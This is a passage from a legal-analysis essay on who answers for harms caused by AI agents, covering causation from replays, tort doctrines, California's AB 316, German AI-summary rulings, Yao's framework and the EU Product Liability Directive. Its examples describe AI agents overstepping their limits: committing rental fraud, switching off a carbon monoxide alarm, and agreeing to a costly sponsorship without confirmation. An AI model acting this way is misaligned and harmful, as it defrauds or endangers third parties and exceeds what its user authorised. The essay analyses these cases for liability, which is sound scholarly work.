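When either of two omissions would have been enough to cause the harm, each party can argue that its own made no difference. Suppose the company's stop button did not work, and the woman never pressed it. She can say that pressing it would have been useless, and the company can say that she would not have pressed a working button. Lawyers know this problem from cases about hired cars with faulty brakes and drivers who never braked. Wright (2001) argues that the driver's failure to brake was the cause, because the driver never used the faulty brakes. Under Halpern's definition, the two omissions together are the cause and each is part of it. Halpern's answer seems better for agents, because Wright's would let a company escape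 liability for a broken safeguard whenever its customers had stopped paying attention, which is when they need the safeguard.

Agents also fail by omission. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 596 failures by customer service agents in simulated airline and retail tasks. They used replay to look for a decisive step, an action after which success was impossible, and found one in only 66 failures (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent simply stopped while it could still have finished the job. An investigator will not find a single action that caused those failures, but can ask who should have noticed the unfinished work.

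### When the same instruction gives different results

A language model's output is partly random, so the same instruction can lead to fraud on one run and to honest furniture sales on the next. The but-for question, whether the harm would have happened without a given contribution, may then have only a statistical answer.

Suppose an investigator has a saved copy of the woman's agent from just before it read her instruction, including the model version, its notes and its permissions. The investigator restores this state 1,000 times, gives the agent her instruction to make money, and lets it work with a simulated letting site and simulated tenants. The agent commits fraud in 150 runs, or 15%. The investigator then repeats the 1,000 runs with a narrow instruction to resell second-hand furniture, and the agent commits fraud in 10 of them, or 1%.

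The excess fraction is the part of the harm rate that disappears under the alternative:

(15 − 1) / 15 ≈ 93%

Next, the investigator restores the broad instruction and adds the missing ownership check. The rate falls only to 9%, because an agent that cannot advertise flats often finds another dishonest scheme. The excess fraction is now (15 − 9) / 15, or 40%.

In a civil case, the claimant must show that causation is more likely than not, a probability above 50%. If the excess fraction is the probability of causation, the nine people could prove that the broad instruction caused their loss but not that the missing check did. The excess fraction is above 50% only when careful conduct would have cut the harm rate by more than half.

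The figures of 93% and 40% can add up to more than 100% because a fraud may depend on both the instruction and the missing check, so they are not shares of responsibility. Each figure also depends on the alternative that the investigator chose. An instruction to "make money lawfully" might have reduced the rate to 6%, for an excess fraction of 60%. The fair comparison is with what a careful person in the woman's position would have typed, and replays cannot determine that because it is a judgment about fault.

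More replays also make the estimate more precise. With 1,000 runs of each version, sampling error leaves a range of about 23% to 53% around the 40% figure, so a court could not be confident whether the true figure was above or below the threshold. With 10,000 runs of each, the range narrows to about 35% to 44%.

### When the fraction is a probability of causation

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that the harm would not have happened without the supposed cause, given that both occurred. This is the but-for test in statistical form. They prove that this probability equals the excess fraction under two assumptions.

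One assumption is exogeneity, or no confounding, which means that whatever determined who was exposed to the cause did not also affect the outcome. An investigator meets this assumption by deciding which instruction each replay receives.

The other is monotonicity, or no prevention, which means that the supposed cause never prevents the harm. Here, it means that adding the missing check would never lead to fraud in a run that would otherwise have been honest. This is much less certain. Suppose that 15 of 100 runs are fraudulent without the check and nine are with it. The check might stop six of the 15 frauds and leave the other nine, in which case it would prevent 40% of the original frauds. But it might instead stop all 15 and provoke nine new ones, because an agent that would have honestly let a real flat cannot prove ownership when checked and forges a document. The rates are the same,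 but in the second case the check would have protected all 15 original victims.

Without monotonicity, Tian and Pearl can give only a range. If *p* is the harm rate in the actual conditions and *q* is the rate under the alternative, then

max(0, *p* − *q*) / *p* ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *q*) / *p*

For the missing check, the range is 40% to 100%, and the excess fraction is only the lower end. Courts have often required a relative risk (*p* divided by *q*) above 2, and Tian and Pearl confirm that this guarantees a probability above 50% if there is no confounding. But *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) warns that a relative risk below 2 does not show that the probability is below 50%. The nine people would still lose on the replays alone, because they have the burden of proof. They might win with evidence from the log, for example if the agent's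 notes showed that it had considered only two plans and that the other was lawful.

Records of ordinary use, unlike replays, can be confounded, but they can also add information. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 died without it, an excess fraction of only 12.5%. Among patients who chose for themselves, half of whom took the drug, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users died. The non-users' deaths amount to 14 per 1,000 of all patients, the same death rate the trial implies if nobody took the drug. So everyone who would have died without the drug was already among the non-users, and every user who died would have lived without it, which makes the probability of necessity 100%. The numbers are contrived, but a company with both test results and records of its customers' use could make the same kind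 of comparison.

A deeper difficulty is that Tian and Pearl treat the hidden factors behind an outcome as fixed, like a patient's genes, whereas a language model's random choices may not be. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that to find out what a model might have answered to a different prompt, one should run it on that prompt. Other researchers keep the random draws the same across both prompts so that the answers stay as similar as possible. Beckers accepts that this is useful for some purposes but denies that it is what people generally mean when they ask what a model might have answered.

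Watson and Beckers (2026) show in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* that if the outcome is truly random and there are no hidden factors, the probability of necessity equals the probability of no harm under the alternative. This is because what happened on the actual run gives no information about how another run would have gone.

| Alternative | Harm rate | Excess fraction | Range without monotonicity | If every run is an independent draw |
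|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow instruction | 1% | 93% | 93–100% | 99% |
| Ownership check | 9% | 40% | 40–100% | 91% |
| Trivial rewording with no effect on the rate | 15% | 0% | 0–100% | 85% |

With independent draws, the company would lose, because a run with the check would probably have been harmless. But a run in which the woman had left out a comma would probably have been harmless too. Any change produces a new draw, and since most runs are harmless, almost anything would count as a but-for cause. This seems a good reason not to use that figure for liability. Watson and Beckers themselves suggest using an ineffective treatment to gauge how much difference chance alone makes.

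Canale and Soulis build such a comparison into every test. They replay the run with the altered action and with the original action, then subtract the second success rate from the first. For the ownership check, the difference would be 91% − 85%, or six percentage points. Dividing that by the original 15% failure rate gives the 40% excess fraction again. Without this control, a lucky success can look like an effect of the altered action. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. Canale and Soulis cite a dataset in which 6.9% of failed runs succeeded when simply rerun. At that rate, up to about 30% of failed runs could succeed by luck at least once in five attempts.

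### Why replays may mislead

All these figures assume that the replays behave like the original run. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a tool that returns an agent to a chosen step, has it decide again, and runs it forward many times. Models that run on a provider's servers can respond differently to identical input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Redoing an early step also redoes every random choice after it, so an irrelevant step can look like a cause because the agent gets a second chance at the step that mattered. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome by more than chance would.

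Saved states can be incomplete without anyone noticing. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored 24 saved states in a simulated environment where tools failed at random. The copies of each state were identical by a standard digital fingerprint, but the restored runs diverged from the live ones in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the current position of the random number generator. Five copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing the copies would not have revealed the problem. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, every restored run matched the live one.

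None of those divergences changed a task's final result, and the excess fraction requires only that replays produce harm at the right rate, not that they match the original action by action. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp are right that anyone who relies on replays should first measure how closely unaltered replays match the original.

The outside world is harder to restore than the agent. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services limit what investigators can reconstruct from a text log. Shah excludes tools with real side effects. In the rental case, nobody can ask the nine people to answer the adverts again, so the investigator needs simulated tenants. The choice of simulation can greatly affect the result. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced the model that played the customer, the score of a text-based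 failure detector fell from 0.805 to 0.547, where 0.5 is chance. In the rental case, if the simulated tenants asked for a viewing before paying, the 15% harm rate might fall to almost nothing.

### Following one action through a team

An investigator may also want to know how a single decision affected the result through what other people and AI systems did afterwards. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) introduced a measure of the part of an action's effect that passes through chosen members of a team. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) used this measure to break down an action's whole effect in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*.

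Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step, an AI system recommends a treatment and a clinician accepts or overrides it. In one run, the clinician accepted the AI system's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment eventually failed. The researchers inferred which random factors were consistent with that run, changed only the decision at step 10, and used those factors to simulate what followed. They estimated that treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding if the clinician had overridden the AI system and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure.

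About 45.6% of this effect came from how the clinician and the AI system would have acted afterwards, and the other 54.4% came from the change in the patient's condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician should perhaps foresee the effect on the patient but not how an unfamiliar AI model would later respond. On that view, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision. The remaining 26.5% corresponds to the AI system's responses, and the calculation does not identify a person who should answer for it.

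This account is more precise than "the clinician should have overridden it", but its precision depends on assumptions. Several causal models can fit the same data yet imply different answers about what would have happened otherwise. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose among them by assuming that the random factors are independent and affect outcomes in a particular orderly way, and they acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice. They also knew their simulated clinician's decision rules, whereas a court would have to guess how a real clinician would have reacted.

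The method can also give instructions too little weight. In another experiment, a language model directed two simulated robots that collected and delivered objects. The researchers changed which object one robot picked up, and the language model responded with a new instruction. The method assigned the model no share of the effect because the model could not alter the environment directly. A human operator should not escape responsibility just because they only give instructions.

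### When nobody can prove whose conduct it was

In two well-known cases, the Supreme Court of California let victims recover even though they could not prove which defendant had harmed them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion at about the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from, so he could not show that either hunter was more likely than not to have caused the injury. The court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole injury. This rule is called alternative liability.

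*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and that caused cancer in some of their daughters. About 200 companies had made it, and by the time the daughters fell ill, many could not find out which company had supplied their mothers. The court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Under this rule, known as market-share liability, each company would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the drug the daughter's mother took. Over many cases, each would pay for roughly as much harm as it had caused.

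Alternative liability fits some harms by AI agents. Suppose two operators' agents both send false adverts to the same tenant, who pays through a link that nobody can trace. Both operators were careless, one of them must have caused the loss, and both are in court. The court in *Summers* also reasoned that defendants can usually explain what happened better than the victim can, and this is even more true of companies that hold the interaction logs.

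The case of the two hunters fits less well if a deployer's software sends each task to one of two models and doesn't record which. Both hunters fired, but only one model did the work, so the other model's developer did nothing to the victim. It would be fairer to hold the deployer responsible for the missing record than to make an uninvolved developer pay.

Market-share liability is a worse fit. It worked for DES because all the companies made essentially the same drug, so a company's sales were a reasonable measure of the harm it did. AI models differ greatly in how often they fail, so a careful developer with many customers would pay for the failures of a careless one with few. The rule might suit deployers that run the same freely downloadable model, but differences in safeguards and permissions could still make one deployment far more dangerous than another. US courts have rarely extended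 the rule beyond DES.

Most disputes about AI supply chains will raise a different problem. The nine people know who built the agent and who ran it, but they don't know whether an ownership check would have saved them. In *Summers*, somebody's carelessness had certainly caused the injury, whereas a missing check with a 40% excess fraction may have made no difference. When a doctor's carelessness reduces a patient's chance of survival, some US states allow damages for the lost chance, even if the patient's chance was below 50% to begin with. Courts have mostly confined this rule to medicine. The EU's product liability rules go further and presume causation in some cases.

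## Deciding who answers for the AI system's part

Even if the nine people prove that the woman's careless instruction or the company's missing check caused their loss, the agent still chose the fraud. They cannot sue it or collect damages from it. The law must either assign the agent's part to the woman, the company or a common fund, or leave the nine people to bear the loss.

### Scope of liability

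Every harm has far more factual causes than a court would want to attach liability to. If the woman's brother had not given her a laptop, the fraud would not have happened. Courts exclude such causes by limiting the scope of liability. Under the latest Restatement of Torts, careless people are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct careless. In one of its illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child. He is liable if the gun goes off and wounds someone, but not if the child drops it and breaks her toe, because handing her the gun was careless due to the risk that it would fire.

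Telling an agent to make money and giving it a payment account is careless because the agent might take money dishonestly. The woman's agent did, so the lost deposits are within the scope of her liability. If a bus had hit one of the nine on his way to see the imaginary flat, his injuries would have been outside that scope.

She could reply that the agent's own choice came between her instruction and the loss. Courts sometimes treat a later act, such as a stranger's deliberate crime, as a superseding cause, which ends the liability of whoever was careless earlier. But a crime does not have this effect if the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. In *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht Co.* (1970), officers supervising young offenders on an island went to bed, and seven of the boys took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords ruled that the Home Office could be liable,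 even though the boys had chosen to take the yacht, because the officers were there to prevent such acts. The argument for a superseding cause is even weaker for an AI agent because the agent, unlike the boys, cannot be sued.

How foreseeable an agent's choice was depends partly on how precisely one describes it. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that developers cannot predict a particular error and users cannot predict the route an agent will take, so foreseeability risks becoming a fiction that courts apply afterwards. The legal scholar Anat Lior has answered that such failures are foreseeable as a class. Tort law mostly supports Lior, because it usually requires that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the way it came about. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. Nobody could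 have expected the explosion, but burns were an obvious danger of leaving lamps where children played.

Yao accepts that general foreseeability can establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not help to divide fault among several parties. That is true, since both the woman and the company could have foreseen that an agent told to make money might cheat someone. But the foreseeability test, unlike the conception test, can distinguish this woman from one who only asked her agent to answer emails. The second woman had much less reason to expect a fraud, so she probably would not be liable, while the company still might be.

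### California's ban on blaming the AI system

Defendants in California who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not assert as a defence that it caused the harm autonomously. This rule, introduced by AB 316 and now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, has applied since 1 January 2026.

The legislature was acting against a defence that had not yet worked. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) mentions no defendant who had won with it and cites Air Canada as one that tried. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02.

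Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, raise any other affirmative defence and show that someone else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

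Claimants must still prove every element of their case. The company that built the woman's agent could not argue that the agent chose fraud by itself, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected it to. Judges will have to distinguish these similar arguments. They could allow any argument that the maker of an ordinary machine could use, without accepting the agent's freedom to choose as an excuse. A carmaker can show that it tested its brakes thoroughly and found nothing wrong, and an AI company should be able to present its tests too.

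AB 316 also does not specify whether the developer or the user should pay. The woman and the company could still blame each other, though neither could blame the agent.

### The operator as the user of a tool

The simplest rule treats an agent as a tool, so its operator answers for using it carelessly. This needs no new law. The Restatement of Agency already described computer programs in 2006 as instruments of the people who use them. The rule also gives the operator a reason to write clear instructions, limit the agent's access to money and check its work.

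The operator pays only if she was careless, which can leave victims without compensation. Suppose the woman had told her agent to resell furniture lawfully, set a spending limit and read its messages every evening, but it still took nine deposits between two checks. She would probably have taken enough care, and the nine people would get no damages from her. As agents become more reliable, careful people will reasonably check them less often, so a larger share of the remaining harms will involve no carelessness by the operator.

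### The operator as a principal

Employers must pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers were careful. This rule, called vicarious liability or *respondeat superior*, can cover fraud. In *Lloyd v. Grace, Smith & Co.* (1912), a clerk at a law firm tricked a widow into signing over her property to him. The House of Lords held the firm liable, although it had not known of the fraud or gained from it.

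In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If a company must pay for an employee's mistakes but not for an AI system's, it has an extra reason to replace the employee. Victims would also be worse off because of a staffing decision they had no part in.

This rule is hard to apply because vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee committed, and an AI system has no legal duties and so cannot commit one. A court would have to ask whether the same act would have been wrongful if a human employee had done it, which is similar to Mukherjee and Chang's functional equivalence. That is fairly easy to decide for a careless mistake. Fraud is harder because it requires a false statement that the speaker knew was false or made without caring whether it was true, so the court would need to decide what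 counts as an agent's knowledge. If the agent had described the flats as invented in its notes, that might settle the matter.

The rule also suits businesses better than private individuals. A company that runs 1,000 agents can predict roughly how often they will fail, buy insurance and include the cost in its prices. The woman can do none of this, and she may already have spent the money. It seems reasonable to make operators vicariously liable for agents they run as part of a business and to hold other people liable only for their own carelessness. The woman might belong in either group, since she is a private individual but was trying to make a profit.

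### Court decisions on companies' own AI systems

German courts have begun to decide whether a company answers for what its AI system writes. In January 2026, a publishing group found that searching Google for its name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI summary that began with "Yes" and attributed subscription traps and frequent name changes to the group. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. The summary mixed up the group with unrelated companies and cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

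LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google on 28 May to stop making most of these claims about the group and its subsidiary. Google had argued that a search engine is liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation, and that users know they should check AI answers. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because it used new wording and contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google had introduced the AI system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court also thought search results deserve special protection because the internet would be unusable without them, whereas people can manage without AI summaries.

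Another reason the Munich court gave for holding Google liable was that some victims would otherwise have no adequate remedy against anyone. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims, and victims of less obvious violations would be unprotected if Google had to act only on obvious ones. This resembles the responsibility gap, but Matthias thought that such gaps might leave nobody responsible.

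The ruling is narrower than some coverage suggests. The publishers obtained an injunction, which does not require fault under German law, so the case does not show that Google would owe damages. They had complained to Google beforehand, and the court left open whether a duty to check a summary might begin only after a complaint. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that the company would appeal.

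Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on this position and cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the matter. But a Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion on 1 June, days after the Munich ruling. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims because users understand an AI summary as drawn from other people's websites.

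These decisions concern what AI systems wrote, not actions such as taking a deposit. Google had built its system and offered it to the public, and Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website, so neither court had to choose between an operator and a separate developer. That choice is the main problem in the rental case.

### Yao's framework

Yao proposes making that choice based on how the person and the agent were working together when the harm occurred. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that people act together when they intend a joint activity, fit their plans to each other's, respond to each other, stay committed and all know this about one another. Yao thinks AI systems only imitate this, but well enough that users trust them as partners, and that harm often follows when the imitation fails.

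Yao distinguishes three types of interaction. In pure tool use, the human controls each step, as with a calculator. In joint planning, one side sets the direction and the other carries it out. Usually the human sets a goal and the AI system chooses the means, but sometimes the AI system recommends an action and the human takes it. In drift, the AI system takes actions unrelated to the human's goal or replaces that goal with another. Yao then matches each type to existing legal doctrine.

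| Interaction | Legal doctrine | Who usually answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker if the tool was defective |
| Joint planning, agent chooses the means | Control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
| Joint planning, human follows AI advice | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The human if the system disclosed its uncertainty, the developer if it did not |
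| Drift | Frolic and detour, then strict product liability | The developer |

Under the control test, someone who hires a worker and controls how the work is done is an employer and is liable for the worker's wrongs. Someone who asks only for a result has hired an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. The "frolic and detour" doctrine covers employees who leave their duties. A delivery driver who stops for coffee is on a detour, and his employer is still liable for his driving. If he takes the van to a party in another city, he is on a frolic, and his employer is not liable.

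The advice category covers lawyers such as those in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would hold the lawyers mainly responsible if ChatGPT had labelled the citations as unverified. If it had presented them as real cases it had retrieved, the developer might share the liability because its system misled the lawyers.

To classify a case, a court puts four questions to the interaction log:

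1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as ordinary means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step without asking for confirmation? A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or falls outside the user's ordinary environment.

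If a chain leads from a goal to the harmful step, the case is joint planning, even if nobody authorised the step. If the chain is missing, or the agent pursued a new goal without putting it to the user, the case is drift. A high-risk step creates a duty to ask for confirmation but does not change the type. Yao applies the questions to the harmful step, not to the whole incident, so an agent can begin in joint planning and later drift.

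Yao's main example of joint planning comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

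Heyneman had set a goal, and buying a sponsorship is an ordinary way to get into such an event, so this is a case of joint planning. But his request for meetings did not authorise a five-figure payment, and the agent made a legal commitment without asking him. Yao concludes that the developer or deployer may be liable if its software let the agent agree to payments without a spending limit or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent a general power to make contracts.

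Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers, the Reasonable Agent Standard. Developers would have to build agents that ask before taking high-risk actions, show how uncertain their advice is, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. A court could hold a missing or selective log against whoever controlled it. A user who knowingly switches an agent to autonomous mode would bear more of the fault, but that would not excuse the developer if the agent then invents defamatory claims about a stranger.

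The four questions are useful because an investigator can answer most of them from a log without studying the model's internals. The second may be the hardest. Almost anything an agent does can look like a means to a goal as broad as "make money", so very few of its actions would count as drift.

### Why the contractor analogy protects the operator too much

Under Yao's questions, the rental fraud counts as joint planning, because fraud was a means to the goal the woman set and her permissions covered the email and payment accounts. She did not control or approve the means, so the control test would generally protect her. The agent that was supposed only to answer emails was drifting, and the frolic rule would clear its operator of responsibility. The company would be the main defendant in both cases, even though only the first woman gave her agent a reason to raise money.

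The Davos case does not properly test this part of the framework. The control test is for deciding whether someone who hired a worker must compensate an injured stranger, but Heyneman was the one who lost money, and his complaint was about the product he was using. Yao's approach looks reasonable there partly because nobody was asking Heyneman to pay a victim.

The independent-contractor rule is fair to strangers mainly because they can sue the contractor. A homeowner who hires a roofing firm does not have to pay for a tile that hits a neighbour, but the roofing firm does, and it probably has insurance. An AI agent has neither money nor insurance. Yao puts the developer in the contractor's place, but the developer did not take on this job and may have a good defence. If the developer's product was not defective, freeing the operator from liability leaves the victim with nobody to sue.

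The control test may not even support Yao's result. The test in US agency law is whether the hirer had the right to control how the work was done, even if she never used that right. An operator can usually read an agent's messages, rewrite its instructions and stop it in the middle of a task. Few employers have that much control over an employee. On this reading, the woman's agent resembles an employee who was left alone for the weekend, and she would be liable for the fraud because the fraud served the purpose she had given the agent.

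Frolic is also a poor match for drift. The driver who takes the van to a party is pursuing his own pleasure, so it seems unfair to hold his employer liable. An AI agent has no private life, and it drifts because of how its developer built it, what it reads while working and what its operator asked for.

Protecting operators who do not control the means would also reward them for paying less attention. A woman who read every advert and carelessly approved one would be worse off than one who slept through the weekend. Yao limits this by allowing a share of fault for users who knowingly grant broad authority, but many people grant it without much thought.

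Tort law's exceptions to the contractor rule already provide a better answer. People who hire contractors are still liable if they carelessly choose an incompetent one or give dangerous instructions, and they often remain liable for especially dangerous work that they delegate. A court could use the four questions to establish what the agent did, and then ask separately whether the operator was careless in choosing it, instructing it, giving it access or leaving it unsupervised. The woman's ignorance of the adverts would not protect her, because she had arranged not to see them.

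### Product liability in the United States

Product liability is the main way to hold the developer liable. In the United States, a claimant who alleges a defective design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. In the rental case, that alternative could be an ownership check. Only the company can add one for every customer at once, and it sees failures across thousands of users, not just the one the woman has seen.

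One reasonable objection is that a general-purpose agent has no fixed use to test it against, and its developer cannot know what each customer will ask for. Another is Yao's warning that unpredictable liability could discourage innovation or push companies toward countries with weaker rules.

US courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will review the ruling. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still sees gaps in liability for AI agents, especially in the liability of model developers.

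A more basic problem for the nine people is that product liability usually covers injury and property damage, but not purely financial losses such as a lost deposit. They would have to sue for negligence or fraud instead, and courts often restrict negligence claims when the only loss is financial.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (2024), explicitly includes software in its definition of a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026.) Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

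The directive would not cover the nine deposits. To see how it works, suppose the woman's agent also manages a flat that she really owns. The agent switches off a carbon monoxide alarm that keeps generating complaints, and the tenant is poisoned.

The tenant would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people may expect or than the law requires, and the court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers can escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market, unless the defect is due to software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. The maker of Matthias's adaptive lift therefore could not avoid liability merely because the lift had changed its own parameters since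 leaving the factory.

The tenant could use the directive's disclosure rule to obtain the interaction log. The court's order must be proportionate and take account of trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the material in an understandable form, so a long log of unexplained tool calls would probably not be enough.

The directive also makes courts presume some of what the tenant would otherwise have to prove:

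- The product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- The defect caused the damage if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is typical of it.
- Either or both are true if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely.

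The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but they matter a great deal when the evidence from replays is inconclusive. In the rental case, the claimants had to prove causation, and a range of 40% to 100% was not enough. In the alarm case, if the tenant established a defect of the kind that typically causes poisoning, the company would have to prove that the defect made no difference, and a similar range would probably not be enough to prove that.

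The woman's carelessness would not reduce what the company owes the tenant, though the company might recover something from her under national law. It also could not exclude its liability in its terms of service. Its best defence might be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI companies may find this defence attractive because nobody can fully predict a neural network's behaviour. But it depends on what was discoverable in general, so it should fail if ordinary testing would have shown that such agents sometimes disable safety devices.

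The supplier of the underlying model could also be liable if the model was a defective component of the agent. An organisation counts as a manufacturer if it sells someone else's agent under its own name, or if it substantially modifies an agent and then puts it on the market. The woman is none of these, so her liability would depend on national law.

### Differences between European countries

EU countries must write the directive's rules into national law by 9 December 2026. Many were late. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three product liability lawyers, counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, with twelve other countries preparing drafts. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that the German parliament passed its law in October. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government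 had not yet put a bill before parliament. The law firm CMS notes that Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, although the rest of the United Kingdom need not.

These delays matter to victims because they generally cannot rely directly on an EU directive against a private company. Until a country passes its own law, its courts must apply the old rules, interpreting them in line with the directive as far as possible.

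The national laws will also differ. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland will not allow the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, which the directive permits it to exclude. Finland and Sweden have also dropped the requirement that a claimant's difficulties be "excessive" before a court presumes a defect or a causal link. The directive does not expressly allow that change, and the EU's courts may have to decide whether it is lawful. If it is, victims of complex AI failures may prefer to sue in those two countries.

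In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims outside product liability. It would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had caused an AI system to do harm. It could have applied to operators as well as developers, and to financial losses where national law allows people to recover them. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People in the EU who lost deposits to an agent like the woman's would therefore depend on each country's ordinary rules on fault.

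### Strict liability and compensation funds

Some scholars would impose liability without proof of fault. David Vladeck argued in 2014 that strict liability might be the only stable rule for highly autonomous machines, because they no longer fit the usual relationship between a principal and an agent. A legislature could make the developer pay for every unlawful loss its AI agents cause, whether or not their design was defective. The nine people would then only need to show that the AI agent took their money.

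Strict liability is the best rule for victims when nobody can reconstruct what happened. It also gives developers a reason to prevent failures that a court would never have identified as defects. But it makes them pay for harms that result mostly from customers' behavior. If the woman had told the agent to advertise imaginary flats, the company would have to pay for her fraud unless the law made an exception for deliberate misuse. With that exception, the parties would again be arguing in court about her instruction.

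A compensation fund or compulsory insurance would spread the cost further and could pay quickly, even if the operator had no money and the company had closed. The revised directive lets EU countries use such schemes when an injured person cannot get compensation because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. Insurers have also begun to sell cover for AI risks, including a policy for small businesses that HSB announced in March 2026.

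Yao objects that insurance alone could make people less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Insurers can reduce this problem by charging more for agents that lack spending limits, confirmation steps or proper logs. To set those prices, they would need to know which designs and habits lead to losses, so someone would still have to investigate what went wrong, though this could happen after the victims were paid.

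### Naming the responsible party in advance

Britain takes a different approach to self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, accepts responsibility for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". She cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and roadworthiness. If the car signals her to take over, her immunity ends after a short transition period. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator has other duties, such as handling breakdowns.

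A separate 2018 law covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to wait for the carmaker, the software company and the user to settle who that was. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027.

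The Act avoids most of the argument over whether an AI system is more like a tool, an employee or a contractor, because everyone knows before the journey who answers for the driving. It also doesn't expect passengers to watch the road for hours in case the software makes a mistake, a task people do badly. The transition period before a person must take over the driving is a weaker part of the scheme, since someone who has been reading may need longer than expected to understand what is happening.

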